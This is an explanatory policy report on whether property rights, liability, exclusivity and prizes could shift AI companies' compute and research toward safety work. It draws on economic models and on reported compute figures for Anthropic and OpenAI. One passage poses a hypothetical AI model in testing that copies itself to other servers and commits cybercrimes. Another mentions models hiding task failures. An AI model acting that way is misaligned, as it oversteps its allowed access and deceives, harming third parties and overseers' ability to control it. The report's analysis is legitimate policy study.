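# Can property and liability rules steer AI investment toward safety research?

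## The question and the legal levers

Private companies build the most capable AI systems and decide how much of their research goes toward making them more capable and how much toward making them safer. Law already influences such decisions in other industries. Patents and other exclusive rights raise the profit on some inventions, liability for accidents raises the cost of selling some products, and governments sometimes pay prizes for results that no market rewards. Whether the same rules could move AI companies' own money toward safety research is an open question. Most of the evidence comes from drugs, medical devices and other fields with a longer record.

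A hospital example shows the basic effect. Each year nearly 30,000 people in the United States die of infections from central-line catheters, which intensive-care units use for monitoring. A drug company might respond by developing a new antibiotic. In *The Continuum of Excludability and the Limits of Patents*, the legal scholars Kapczynski and Syed (2013) describe another remedy, a checklist of hygiene steps such as hand washing, which cut these infections by about two-thirds. Even if the antibiotic and the checklist saved the same number of lives and cost the same to develop, the antibiotic would be the better investment, because its owner can charge for every dose and easily spot a rival's copy. To charge for the checklist, its inventor would have to find out what doctors and nurses do at the bedside, even with a valid patent. Kapczynski and Syed concede that hospitals' written protocols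 would give some evidence of its use, but the checklist would still be much harder to charge for than a drug.

Economists use the term "direction of innovation" for which problems research effort goes to, as distinct from how much research people do. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2022*, from the United Nations' patent agency, WIPO, defines it as the sum of the decisions that individuals, firms, universities and governments make about which technological opportunities to pursue. A change in the law can alter this direction without changing total research spending.

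### How a rule reaches a research budget

According to the US Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a drug company's research spending depends on the revenue it expects from a new drug, the expected cost of developing it, and the policies that affect supply and demand. In CBO's *Drug Development Model* (2025), a company starts the final trial if *p* × *R* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *R* the revenue that success would bring, and *C* the cost of the trial. Earlier trials follow the same rule, except that success brings only the option of running the next trial.

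Suppose a drug's final trial costs $90 million and has a 60 percent chance of success. If success would bring in $140 million, the expected revenue is $84 million, and the company drops the trial. If a longer period without competitors raises the revenue from success to $160 million, the expected revenue is $96 million, and the trial goes ahead. AI companies make the same calculation whenever they assign engineers and computing power to one project over another. Each lever below affects some part of this calculation.

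### Rights in inventions

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a set time, which raises *R*. In the United States the term is 20 years from the filing of the application. Companies usually file long before they have anything to sell, so the effective patent life, the time left once a product can be sold, is often much shorter, as the US drug regulator, the FDA, explains in *Small Business Assistance*. A company that files at the start of a twelve-year development programme has eight years left. Defenders of patents, following the economist Harold Demsetz, argue that patents direct research well because the reward depends on what buyers will pay, and buyers know more about their needs than officials do. Kapczynski and Syed reply that the reward also depends on how easily the owner can detect and stop copying, which need not be related to the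 invention's value. Longer or broader patents do not solve this problem. A patent on an AI training method would have the same problem, since a rival can use the method inside its own data centre, where the owner cannot see it.

Regulators can also grant exclusivity by temporarily refusing to approve competitors' copies. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* lists seven years for drugs for rare diseases, five for new chemical entities, and six extra months for companies that study their drugs in children. Legislators can grant this kind of right for an activity they want to encourage, whether or not it yields an invention. The six months for paediatric studies extend the patents and exclusivity that the company already holds on the same active ingredient, so the reward grows with the existing drug's sales, regardless of how much is learned from the study. Safety-work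 exclusivity, which would give a firm extra exclusivity for doing specified safety research, follows this model. It requires either an existing right to extend or a regulator whose approval competitors need before they can sell.

US trade secret law, quoted in the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1127*, protects methods, processes, programs and code if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret and they have economic value because others do not know them. Protection has no fixed term and ends when the secret gets out. It raises the return on research whose results a company can use without revealing them, such as a cheaper way to train a model. It suits safety work less well because a secret safety method protects only the users of one company's products, and outsiders who cannot examine the method have little reason to believe that it works.

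### Responsibility for harm, and rewards for results

Liability can make safety research worth funding by making a company pay for accidents. Under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose $1 million of research would lower the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. The research prevents $3 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs. Under strict liability the company saves that $3 million in expected damages, so it does the research. Under negligence it has the same incentive only if a court would find it careless for skipping the research. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that both rules lead to the right level of care when courts can determine what care was due and what care the company took. But Shavell lists research and development among the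 behaviours that are hard to include in a negligence standard. A court can judge whether a company tested its product before release much more easily than whether it should have invented a better test five years earlier.

In theory, strict liability gives companies the stronger incentive to fund safety research. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose making robot manufacturers pay for accidents in which nobody was negligent, so that manufacturers gain from investing in safer designs. The incentive weakens if a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages a court could award. If the company in the example had only $20 million in assets, it would not spend $1 million on research, because the research would reduce its expected payments by only $600,000. This problem matters most for catastrophic accidents, because the damages can exceed the assets of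 even a large firm.

A liability shield removes or limits a company's liability, often on conditions that determine whether it encourages or discourages safety research. An unconditional shield makes a risky product cheaper to sell and removes the savings on liability that safety research would have brought. A shield open only to companies that meet a safety standard works more like a payment for meeting it, worth as much as the lawsuits it prevents, so a company that expects few lawsuits will not spend much to qualify. Once a company qualifies, it may have little legal reason to do better than the standard.

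Prizes pay for a result directly. The winner earns a return and, as Kapczynski and Syed point out, everyone else can still use the result, which makes prizes well suited to things like the checklist. Similarly, a purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set standard. Both add to *R* without relying on a patent, whereas a tax credit for research lowers *C*. But the sponsor of a prize or purchase commitment must decide in advance what counts as success and how much it is worth, which is hard for a problem that researchers cannot yet specify well.

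### Two meanings of "property and liability rules"

In this report, property rules are rights in inventions, and liability rules are rules about responsibility for harm. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) uses the same terms differently, for two ways of protecting any legal entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a value set by a court or another arm of the state. Both rules can protect the same house. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, while the government can take it for a public purpose and pay compensation.

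Patents are property in the ordinary sense, but in Calabresi and Melamed's terms they can fall under either a property rule or a liability rule. An ordinary patent falls under a property rule because its owner can refuse a licence. If the law obliges the owner to license everyone at a set royalty, the patent falls under a liability rule, though it has nothing to do with accidents. The law professor Yonathan Arbel has suggested something close to this for AI in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). Patent holders would license safety methods on fair and non-discriminatory terms at modest royalties, so that inventors earn something while the methods spread.

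### Safety research and capability research

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Here it covers alignment and AI security. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, such as training a model to admit that it failed at a task when it could have hidden the failure. AI security protects models and the systems around them against theft, tampering and misuse, for instance by guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as completing longer programming jobs.

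Much research improves both safety and the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers people prefer. This makes the model more likely to do what its users intend, and it also makes a better product. Companies developed the method without being paid extra to do so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses it as an example of safety research that companies have refined extensively and that remains central to leading systems.

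This overlap is a practical problem for any law that rewards safety work. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a company can appear to make safety progress just by building a stronger model. Arbel doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies, given how much they already spend on capabilities. That addresses fraud better than relabelling, because a company needs no scheme to claim a reward for dual-purpose work it was going to do anyway.

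### Why private safety research may fall short

One reason is spillovers, the benefits of research that go to those who did not pay for it. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use the design. Drivers of every brand benefited, but Volvo paid for the research. A company that publishes a good method for inspecting AI models is in a similar position. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that AI safety research is especially prone to spillovers because it mostly produces ideas and algorithms. Trout also argues that exploratory work adds large costs before a company sees any return.

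Companies may do enough research even when most of the benefit spills over to others, as long as their own share covers their costs. WIPO put the social benefit of COVID-19 vaccines at $70.5 trillion, 887 times the private benefit, yet judged that successful vaccines would probably have appeared without public research money, because the private benefit alone was large. Capability research has spillovers too, since it also consists of ideas and algorithms. Spillovers can therefore explain why companies do too little research in general, but they explain why companies favor capability research over safety research only if companies keep a smaller share of the gains from safety work.

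Harm to outsiders is one such reason. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has some incentive to make it safer even without lawsuits. People who never bought the product have no such influence. Trout gives an example of each case. If an AI coding agent introduces a fault that shuts down a client's platform, the developer may lose the client. If a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits cybercrimes, the victims may have no dealings with the developer.

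The choice of legal lever depends on whom a safety method benefits. Exclusivity helps a company charge for a method that buyers want and rivals would otherwise copy. It does little for a method that protects only third parties, because no customer will pay more for it. For that kind of method, liability can make the company take third parties' losses into account, and a prize can fund the method directly. Exclusivity could still work if the law rewarded the method with exclusive rights over something customers do want, as the paediatric extension rewards drug companies for testing medicines in children.

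### Natural experiments

Economists usually cannot test these levers by assigning laws to companies at random. They look instead for natural experiments, which are changes in law or other events that affected some firms or products and not others. Comparing research before and after a new law would be misleading on its own, because science, prices and demand also change. The unaffected firms or products serve as a control group, which researchers use to estimate what would have happened without the law.

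Suppose a law extends exclusivity for drugs against disease A but not disease B. Companies start 40 trials a year for A before the law and 70 after it. For B, the number goes from 60 to 75. Trials for A rise by 30, but trials for B rise by 15 without the extension, so the estimated effect of the law is 15 additional trials a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The estimate rests on the assumption that A and B would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, legislators chose disease A because a scientific breakthrough was already drawing companies to it.

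Studies of the direction of innovation can also make redirected research look like new research. If the law leads companies to cancel five trials for B and start five for A, comparing A with B shows an effect of ten, although the total number of trials has not changed. This matters for AI because a company might pay for more safety research by cutting capability research, cutting other safety research, or spending more overall.

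Even a sound estimate of a law's effect directly describes only the firms that the law affected. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2018) review empirical studies of liability and innovation to see what they suggest about robots and AI. Applying such results to AI companies requires arguing that these companies resemble the firms studied, especially in whether they could pay the damages they might owe and how easily rivals can copy their inventions.

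## What AI companies spend on safety research and how they protect it

To test whether a law moved AI companies toward safety research, an economist would need to know how much of it they did before the law. Companies publish only fragments of this information, and the most useful concern compute, the processing time on specialised chips. Compute is the largest expense of the leading AI companies, and the same chips can run models for customers, train stronger models or test ways of making models safer. How a company divides its chips is therefore a fairly good guide to its priorities.

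### How companies divide their compute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, as the research organisation Epoch AI reports.

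Much of this compute does not go to serving paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), brings together estimates by Epoch AI's researchers and figures from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
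|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

Anthropic's accounts imply that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more went to research, model development, the company's own use of its models, and people who use Claude for free, so research alone could be well below 73 percent. All five figures also combine safety research with everything else, so they don't show how much safety research there was.

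Anthropic has published one estimate that separates safety work from other research. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. Gan reports that Anthropic estimates safety work took about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026. The week was July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

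If research took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, as in the 2025 estimate, and safety took 6 percent of that, safety research would take 3.6 percent of the total. With total compute spending of $10 billion a quarter, that would be $360 million a quarter. The inputs come from different periods, so this is only a rough indication of scale, but it suggests that a small share can be a lot of money.

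One week is also a weak baseline. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for other research, then starts a training run that needs 50 more. The safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent even though the amount of safety work is unchanged. A law that used this week as its baseline could therefore reward or penalise a company for the timing of its training runs. Anthropic's staff also sorted the week's work using best-effort labels, because the company did not keep accounts designed for the purpose.

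Bengio and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal Gan cites, call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That category may cover more kinds of work than Anthropic's safety label, and the proposal refers to budgets, which include salaries. Even so, differences in definition don't easily explain the gap between 6 percent and a third.

The share of compute a company devotes to safety also doesn't reflect how much time it allows for safety work. Anthropic says in its S-1 that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. A delay can cost a company a great deal of revenue without raising that share. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which assesses models for dangerous abilities, reportedly rushed its evaluations of GPT-4o to finish in time for the launch. Haykel adds in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that an internal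 analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own standard for harmful persuasion.

### What more safety research would displace

Lack of money does not seem to limit safety research, at least at Anthropic. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Chips are scarcer than money. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers from this that the company sells customers less computing than they would buy because it values using the compute for research more than the revenue. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals.

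This matters for every lever in the previous section, because a reward for safety research has to exceed the value of using the same chips for capability research, which may be more than customers would pay for them. Suppose customers would pay $10 million to use a block of chips, but the company keeps it for capability research that it values at $15 million. A $12 million reward for using the block for safety research would exceed what customers would pay, but it wouldn't change the company's decision unless the safety research were worth at least $3 million to the company for other reasons.

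Anthropic also can't quickly avoid the choice by buying more compute, because it procures most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. In the first years after a new law, extra safety research would therefore have to run mainly on chips that the company had already assigned to something else.

Competition makes the choice even harder. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together, but Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. When Anthropic published its figures, it noted that it expected them to change under a joint slowdown.

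### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. As Gan reports, it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to this work over four years. Haykel inaccurately describes the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute budget.

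The difference is large for a fast-growing company. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in the year of its pledge, has secured no more than that, and sets aside 20 units a year for four years. If its total use triples each year, close to the growth that You finds in OpenAI's compute spending, it uses 2,700 units in the fourth year. The 20 units are then 0.7 percent of the total, but the company has still kept its pledge. The wording could even be read as requiring only 20 units in total over the four years.

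OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. The sources were unnamed and some may have had grievances, but their account agrees with what Leike said publicly. It does not show how much compute the team received.

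That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. Under that description, work outside the superalignment team could count toward the total, so an outsider could no longer judge the pledge by looking at that team alone and would need to know which projects OpenAI classified as safety.

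More recent commitments do not specify how much companies will devote to safety research. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord does not require any compute for safety research, as Gan points out, so a company could comply fully without changing its research budget.

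### What machine-learning researchers think

Many AI researchers would like safety to get more attention. Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 70 percent of those who answered a question on AI safety research said society should prioritise it "more" or "much more" than it did at the time, compared with 49 percent in a similar survey in 2016.

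The question defined safety research as work aimed primarily at reducing risks, beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway, so respondents were not simply endorsing everything that makes a model more reliable. But only about 15 percent of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The researchers also ran the survey in late 2023, before most of the spending described above.

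The survey question also didn't ask what respondents would give up for more safety research, and they could have been thinking of research by universities or governments. An AI company that moves chips to safety research gives up a stronger model or some revenue. The survey is decent evidence that many experts see a shortfall, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is or whether companies should fill it.

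### How companies protect what they learn

AI companies appear to protect their knowledge of how to build strong models mainly through secrecy. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors.

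METR had negotiated a right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but cannot check most of the reasoning. The speed of AI research matters to the public because it affects how soon dangerous systems might arrive, but publishing the details would help rivals go faster. A law requiring companies to publish such evidence would protect the public better but also reveal the methods to competitors.

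Anthropic was more open about measurement. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company published its methods for tracking compute and AI-led research so that other companies could apply them. A company loses little when a rival adopts its measurement method, and may gain if regulators adopt it too. Companies also have a safety reason to withhold some results, because a detailed account of how a misuse filter fails would help people get past it.

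Secrecy cannot protect everything, because customers see what a model produces. A rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation, without seeing the original's weights or code. Companies try to prevent this by contract. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Contracts do less to stop knowledge from leaving with employees. California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law still apply, but it is hard to stop researchers from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

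AI companies also patent their work, though patents seem to matter less in AI than in the drug industry. Google obtained a US patent in 2019 on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Its researchers had already published the design in 2017, and rivals built their products on it. Patents are poorly suited to training methods, because the applicant has to describe the method publicly and copying is hard to detect.

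Counting patents would be a poor way to measure safety research, because copying is easier to detect for some methods than for others. A filter that blocks dangerous requests affects what users see, so its owner has some chance of spotting a copy. A method for training a model to be honest leaves fewer traces. A company could therefore do a lot of research on honesty training and own patents only on its filters. Counts of published papers are also biased, toward work a company can release without helping its rivals.

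Safety exclusivity can work only if it offers companies something better than these existing protections. That may be easy for many safety methods, since a company that already publishes a method earns nothing from excluding others. For methods that also make models more capable, exclusivity would have to be worth more to the company than secrecy.

### Telling safety work from capability work

Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute. It uses 4 for work that only improves safety, such as protecting model weights from theft, 10 for work that makes models both safer and more useful, such as training them to follow instructions, and 86 for making models more capable. The company can truthfully report a safety share of 4 percent or 14 percent, depending on how it classifies the 10 units. If a law paid for every unit of safety research, the company could claim payment for all 14 without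 changing its research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would resolve the doubt against the company by counting compute as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In the example, this gives 4 percent. The strict rule makes sense for their purpose of verifying a slowdown in AI development, because a looser rule would let companies continue capability research by labeling it safety research. The drawback of using it to reward safety research is that a company would get no reward for methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback.

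A broad definition of safety research can include too much. Haykel's list of research that should qualify for public support has eight areas, including alignment, security, data privacy, fairness and how people collaborate with AI. Work on collaboration could easily include features that a company would build anyway to attract customers.

Even with an agreed definition, someone has to apply it to each project. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every research workload with its owner, code and datasets. AI systems and people would then classify the workloads, and an outside auditor would check the results. Companies would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that were not classified as capability research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. Anthropic would have to change its practices to do this, since it says in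 its S-1 that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Dean and Larsen worry that companies could misclassify capability research or move it to compute outside the accounts. Misclassification can also happen without deliberate deception, as staff learn which labels their managers prefer. With strong auditing, they argue, the error could stay at about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check whether capability research has fallen by half. But if the 6 percent refers to all compute, it is larger than the whole safety share in the rough calculation above, and an auditor could miss a doubling of safety research or approve a claimed doubling that never happened.

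Rewarding results would avoid having to classify projects, but safety gains are also hard to separate from capability gains. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found support for Arbel's point that safety scores rise with general capability. They tested dozens of models on general tasks, combined each model's results into one capability score, and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. More capable models reliably did better on many of those benchmarks.

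Suppose models with a capability score of 70 usually get 60 on some safety test, and models with a capability score of 80 usually get 68. A company replaces a typical model with a capability score of 70 with a new one that scores 80 and gets 69 on the safety test. Its safety score has risen by nine points, but eight of them would be expected from the increase in capability alone. Users may really benefit from the nine points, but a prize for them would mostly pay for capability research.

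Paying only for the last point would be an improvement, but the company might have earned that point by training on questions that resemble the test, and the expected score depends on which other models are used for comparison. More importantly, most benchmarks measure behaviour in situations that researchers can safely set up, and nobody can stage the accidents that worry people most.

Gan suggests a more fundamental measure, the rate at which particular safety work reduces the assessed risk of a catastrophe. A cheap method that halves the risk would count as more valuable than an expensive one that changes it little, however either is labeled. But this measure is harder to apply than chip-hours, which a computer can log, because a person has to judge how likely a catastrophe was before and after the research. A company with money at stake would have good reason to dispute that judgment.

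## Models of how exclusivity and liability direct research

A reward for one kind of research changes a company's plans only if that research then pays better than the project it would displace. The economic theory of directed technical change is about this comparison. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) identified two main forces. High prices attract inventors to technologies that use scarce inputs, and large markets attract them to technologies that use abundant ones. The two forces often conflict because technologies that use scarce inputs tend to have small markets.

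### Choosing between two lines of research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to clean and dirty energy. In their model, each scientist picks one of the two lines at the start of a period. A scientist who succeeds improves an existing machine and holds a patent on it for that period. With clean energy as line 1 and dirty energy as line 2, scientists compare the expected profits, Π:

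Π₁/Π₂ = (η₁/η₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(1/(1−α)) × (L₁/L₂) × (A₁/A₂)

If the result is above 1, clean research pays better. The terms are:

- η, the chance that research in the line succeeds.
- p, the price of the energy that the line's machines help to produce. The number α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much production relies on machines as opposed to labour. It makes the exponent larger than 1, so price differences count more than proportionally.
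- L, the number of workers in the line, which determines how many machines an inventor can sell.
- A, the quality of the technology so far. Inventors build on existing machines, so a 10 percent improvement is worth more in the line that is already ahead.

Suppose research is equally likely to succeed in both lines, α is one-third, and clean technology is half as good as dirty technology. Buyers switch easily between the two, so a 1 percent rise in the relative price of clean energy cuts its relative use by about 4 percent. The higher price of clean energy doubles the relative return to clean research, but the clean market is only a quarter as large and the technology half as good. Multiplying 2 by ¼ by ½ gives ¼, so clean research earns about a quarter as much as dirty research, and scientists choose the dirty line. Their work widens dirty technology's lead, which makes the next group even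 more likely to choose it.

A subsidy could break this cycle, but it would have to make clean research about four times as profitable. If the government waited until clean technology was only a third as good as dirty technology, the subsidy would have to make clean research nine times as profitable. Once clean technology had caught up, the government could end the subsidy and scientists would keep working on clean technology. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore favour a strong, early and temporary intervention. In their baseline simulation, all research should switch to clean technology immediately, although production takes about seven decades to become 90 percent clean.

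The result reverses if the two lines complement each other, because progress in one then increases demand for the other. If a 1 percent price rise cut relative use by only half a percent, clean research in the example would be about 26 percent more profitable than dirty research, even though clean technology is behind. How a reward would redirect research therefore depends on whether buyers treat the two kinds of product as alternatives or want them together.

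Pollution doesn't appear in the formula, so scientists ignore it unless the law puts a price on it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines a tax on emissions with a subsidy for clean research. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be so high that it distorted production more than necessary. Liability for harm resembles the tax, and exclusivity for a chosen line of research resembles the subsidy, so the same reasoning suggests using them together.

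The model has a fixed number of scientists, so every scientist who moves to clean research leaves dirty research. It therefore can't show whether a subsidy would increase research overall. But *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews ample evidence for the model's basic prediction that innovation responds to incentives such as higher energy prices.

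### Why a fixed patent term penalises slow projects

In this model the patents last equally long for both lines, so they don't affect the comparison. Real patents can favour one line over another even when the law treats every invention alike, because the patent term usually starts before the product is ready. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, explain that drug companies don't wait to file because a rival might file first, or their own clinical trials might disclose the drug and make it unpatentable.

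Consider two drugs that would earn the same profit in each year of sales. Both have a 20-year patent, but one reaches the market after 5 years and the other after 12. The company discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, and copies drive its profit to zero when the patent ends. If a drug takes *T* years to reach the market and profits arrive at the end of each year, its value per dollar of yearly profit is:

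V = 1/1.1^(T+1) + 1/1.1^(T+2) + … + 1/1.1^20

The fast drug is worth $4.72 and the slow one $1.70. The slow drug is worth less because its profits come later and because it has only 8 years of protected sales, compared with 15 for the fast drug. If the slow drug also had 15 years of protected sales, it would be worth $2.42. Delay therefore accounts for $2.30 of the $3.02 difference, and the lost patent years account for $0.72.

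Delay has the larger effect, but this isn't a flaw in the patent system, because patients also benefit less from a drug that arrives later. At a 10 percent discount rate, waiting another seven years alone lowers a drug's value by 49 percent for both society and the company, and the fixed patent term raises the company's loss to 64 percent. Budish and colleagues call the gap between the two losses a distortion, because it can lead a company to choose a fast project over a slow one that would do more good.

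The $0.72 can decide whether a project goes ahead. If each drug would earn $100 million a year and cost $200 million to develop, the company would develop the fast drug, worth $472 million, and drop the slow one, worth $170 million. If the patent term started at the first sale, the slow drug would be worth $242 million and the company would develop it too.

In extreme cases the patent is worth nothing. Budish and colleagues give the example of a vaccine for 20-year-old men that prevents prostate cancer, which mostly affects men aged 50 or older. A trial long enough to show that the vaccine worked would outlast the patent. A drug that extends late-stage patients' survival from six months to eight would do less good, but a company could test it quickly and sell it under patent for many years.

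Starting the period of exclusivity at the first sale would not help with corporate short-termism, where a company discounts the future more heavily than society does. If the company used a discount rate of 15 percent, waiting seven more years would cut the present value of its profits by 62 percent, even with the same number of protected years. Budish and colleagues found that private funders avoid slow cancer trials more than public funders do, but they could not determine from their data how much of this difference was due to patents and how much to short-termism.

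Patent expiry also matters less when products become obsolete quickly. If a better product replaces the slow drug three years after launch, the drug is off the market by year 15 and its owner loses nothing when the patent expires in year 20. A company also doesn't depend on its patent if rivals cannot copy the product. The distortion should therefore be largest for products that take a long time to develop, stay useful for decades and are easy to copy.

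### How liability rewards safer designs

Liability makes risky products more expensive to sell. Daughety and Reinganum (1995), in *Product Safety*, model a company that tries one design after another until it finds one it is willing to sell. Each attempt costs money, and the company learns how safe a design is only after developing it, while safer designs cost more to manufacture.

Suppose a safer machine costs $10 more to make and lowers the chance of an injury from 2 percent to 1 percent. An injury costs $4,000 in total. If the company has to pay $3,000 of that, the safer design saves it $30 per machine in expected damages, so it has good reason to look for such designs. If it has to pay only $500, the safer design saves it $5, which is less than the extra $10 it costs to make. The company may then do research to find cheaper, less safe versions of its product. Daughety and Reinganum give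 the example of a very safe drug made from a rare plant, whose maker might look for a cheaper synthetic version with worse side effects.

This perverse result depends on buyers not knowing how safe the machine is. In the second case buyers bear $3,500 of each injury, so informed buyers would pay up to $35 more for the safer design, and the company would profit from selling it. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that liability can improve safety only if there is some market failure, such as buyers who don't know the risks. Injuries to people who never bought the product are another market failure.

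When buyers can't see how safe a machine is, companies do less research than they would if buyers could, even when liability is high. A company with a safe machine can show that it is safe by charging a low price and selling many, because a company with a risky machine would face too many lawsuits to do the same. But the low price uses up part of what the company gains from a safer design, so it stops searching for a safer one earlier. Daughety and Reinganum find that, before starting its research, such a company would welcome a minimum safety standard, because excluding the riskiest designs would let it show that its design is safe with a smaller price cut.

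As liability rises, a company's investment in safety research before a product goes on sale can first rise and then fall. *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2012) shows this with a model of a company that can also fix problems later, for example by recalling the product. Higher liability makes buyers more willing to buy, so the company can spread the cost of research over more sales. But it also makes the company more willing to recall faulty products, which reduces the need to prevent faults in advance.

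A simplified example shows how recalls can replace research. Suppose a fault would cause $100 million of harm to customers unless the company recalled the product for $30 million. Testing before the launch would lower the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 5 percent. Customers know the risks and pay less for the product to offset any harm they expect to bear. If the company is liable for $20 million, it won't spend $30 million on a recall. Each fault costs it $20 million in damages, and it loses the other $80 million, in expectation, through lower prices, so testing is worth $5 million to it. If it is liable for the full $100 million, it recalls the product, so a fault costs it only $30 million and testing is worth $1.5 million.

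In this example, higher liability makes the company willing to spend less on testing, yet customers are safer because the recall prevents the harm. Less safety research therefore doesn't always mean less safety. But the recall only works if the company notices the fault and acts before anyone gets hurt. If the harm is immediate or irreversible, recalls can't replace research. Chen and Hua also find that full liability tends to be best for society when the potential loss is large, while partial liability can be better when the loss is small.

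More severe liability after a recall may also lead a manufacturer to leave the product on the market longer, as Ben-Shahar (2004) argues in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*. The details of the law therefore matter as well as the amount of damages, because a rule that rewards prompt recalls and a rule that penalises them could both count as "more liability".

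Companies may also try to avoid liability by contract. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier 2020) models a market in which the customers who value a product most also have the most accidents. If these accidents make them the most reluctant buyers, the company accepts liability and invests enough in safety to keep them. If they would buy anyway, the company disclaims liability and invests too little, because the buyers it might lose have few accidents and care less about safety.

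### How liability can deter new products

The same damages that make a safer design attractive can also keep new products off the market. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes a company deciding whether to replace an old product with a new one. Suppose the old product would earn $50 million, and the new one would earn $70 million but cost $30 million to develop. The company keeps the old product. If lawsuits reduce the old product's profit to $35 million, the company introduces the new one. But if the lawsuits also take up engineers' time and raise the development cost to $40 million, the company keeps the old product.

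Galasso and Luo mention other reasons for delay. Legal advisers warn companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the plaintiff's lawyers may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Companies may also wait until the courts have settled what safety standard will apply. These reasons affect when a company launches a product more than whether it does the research.

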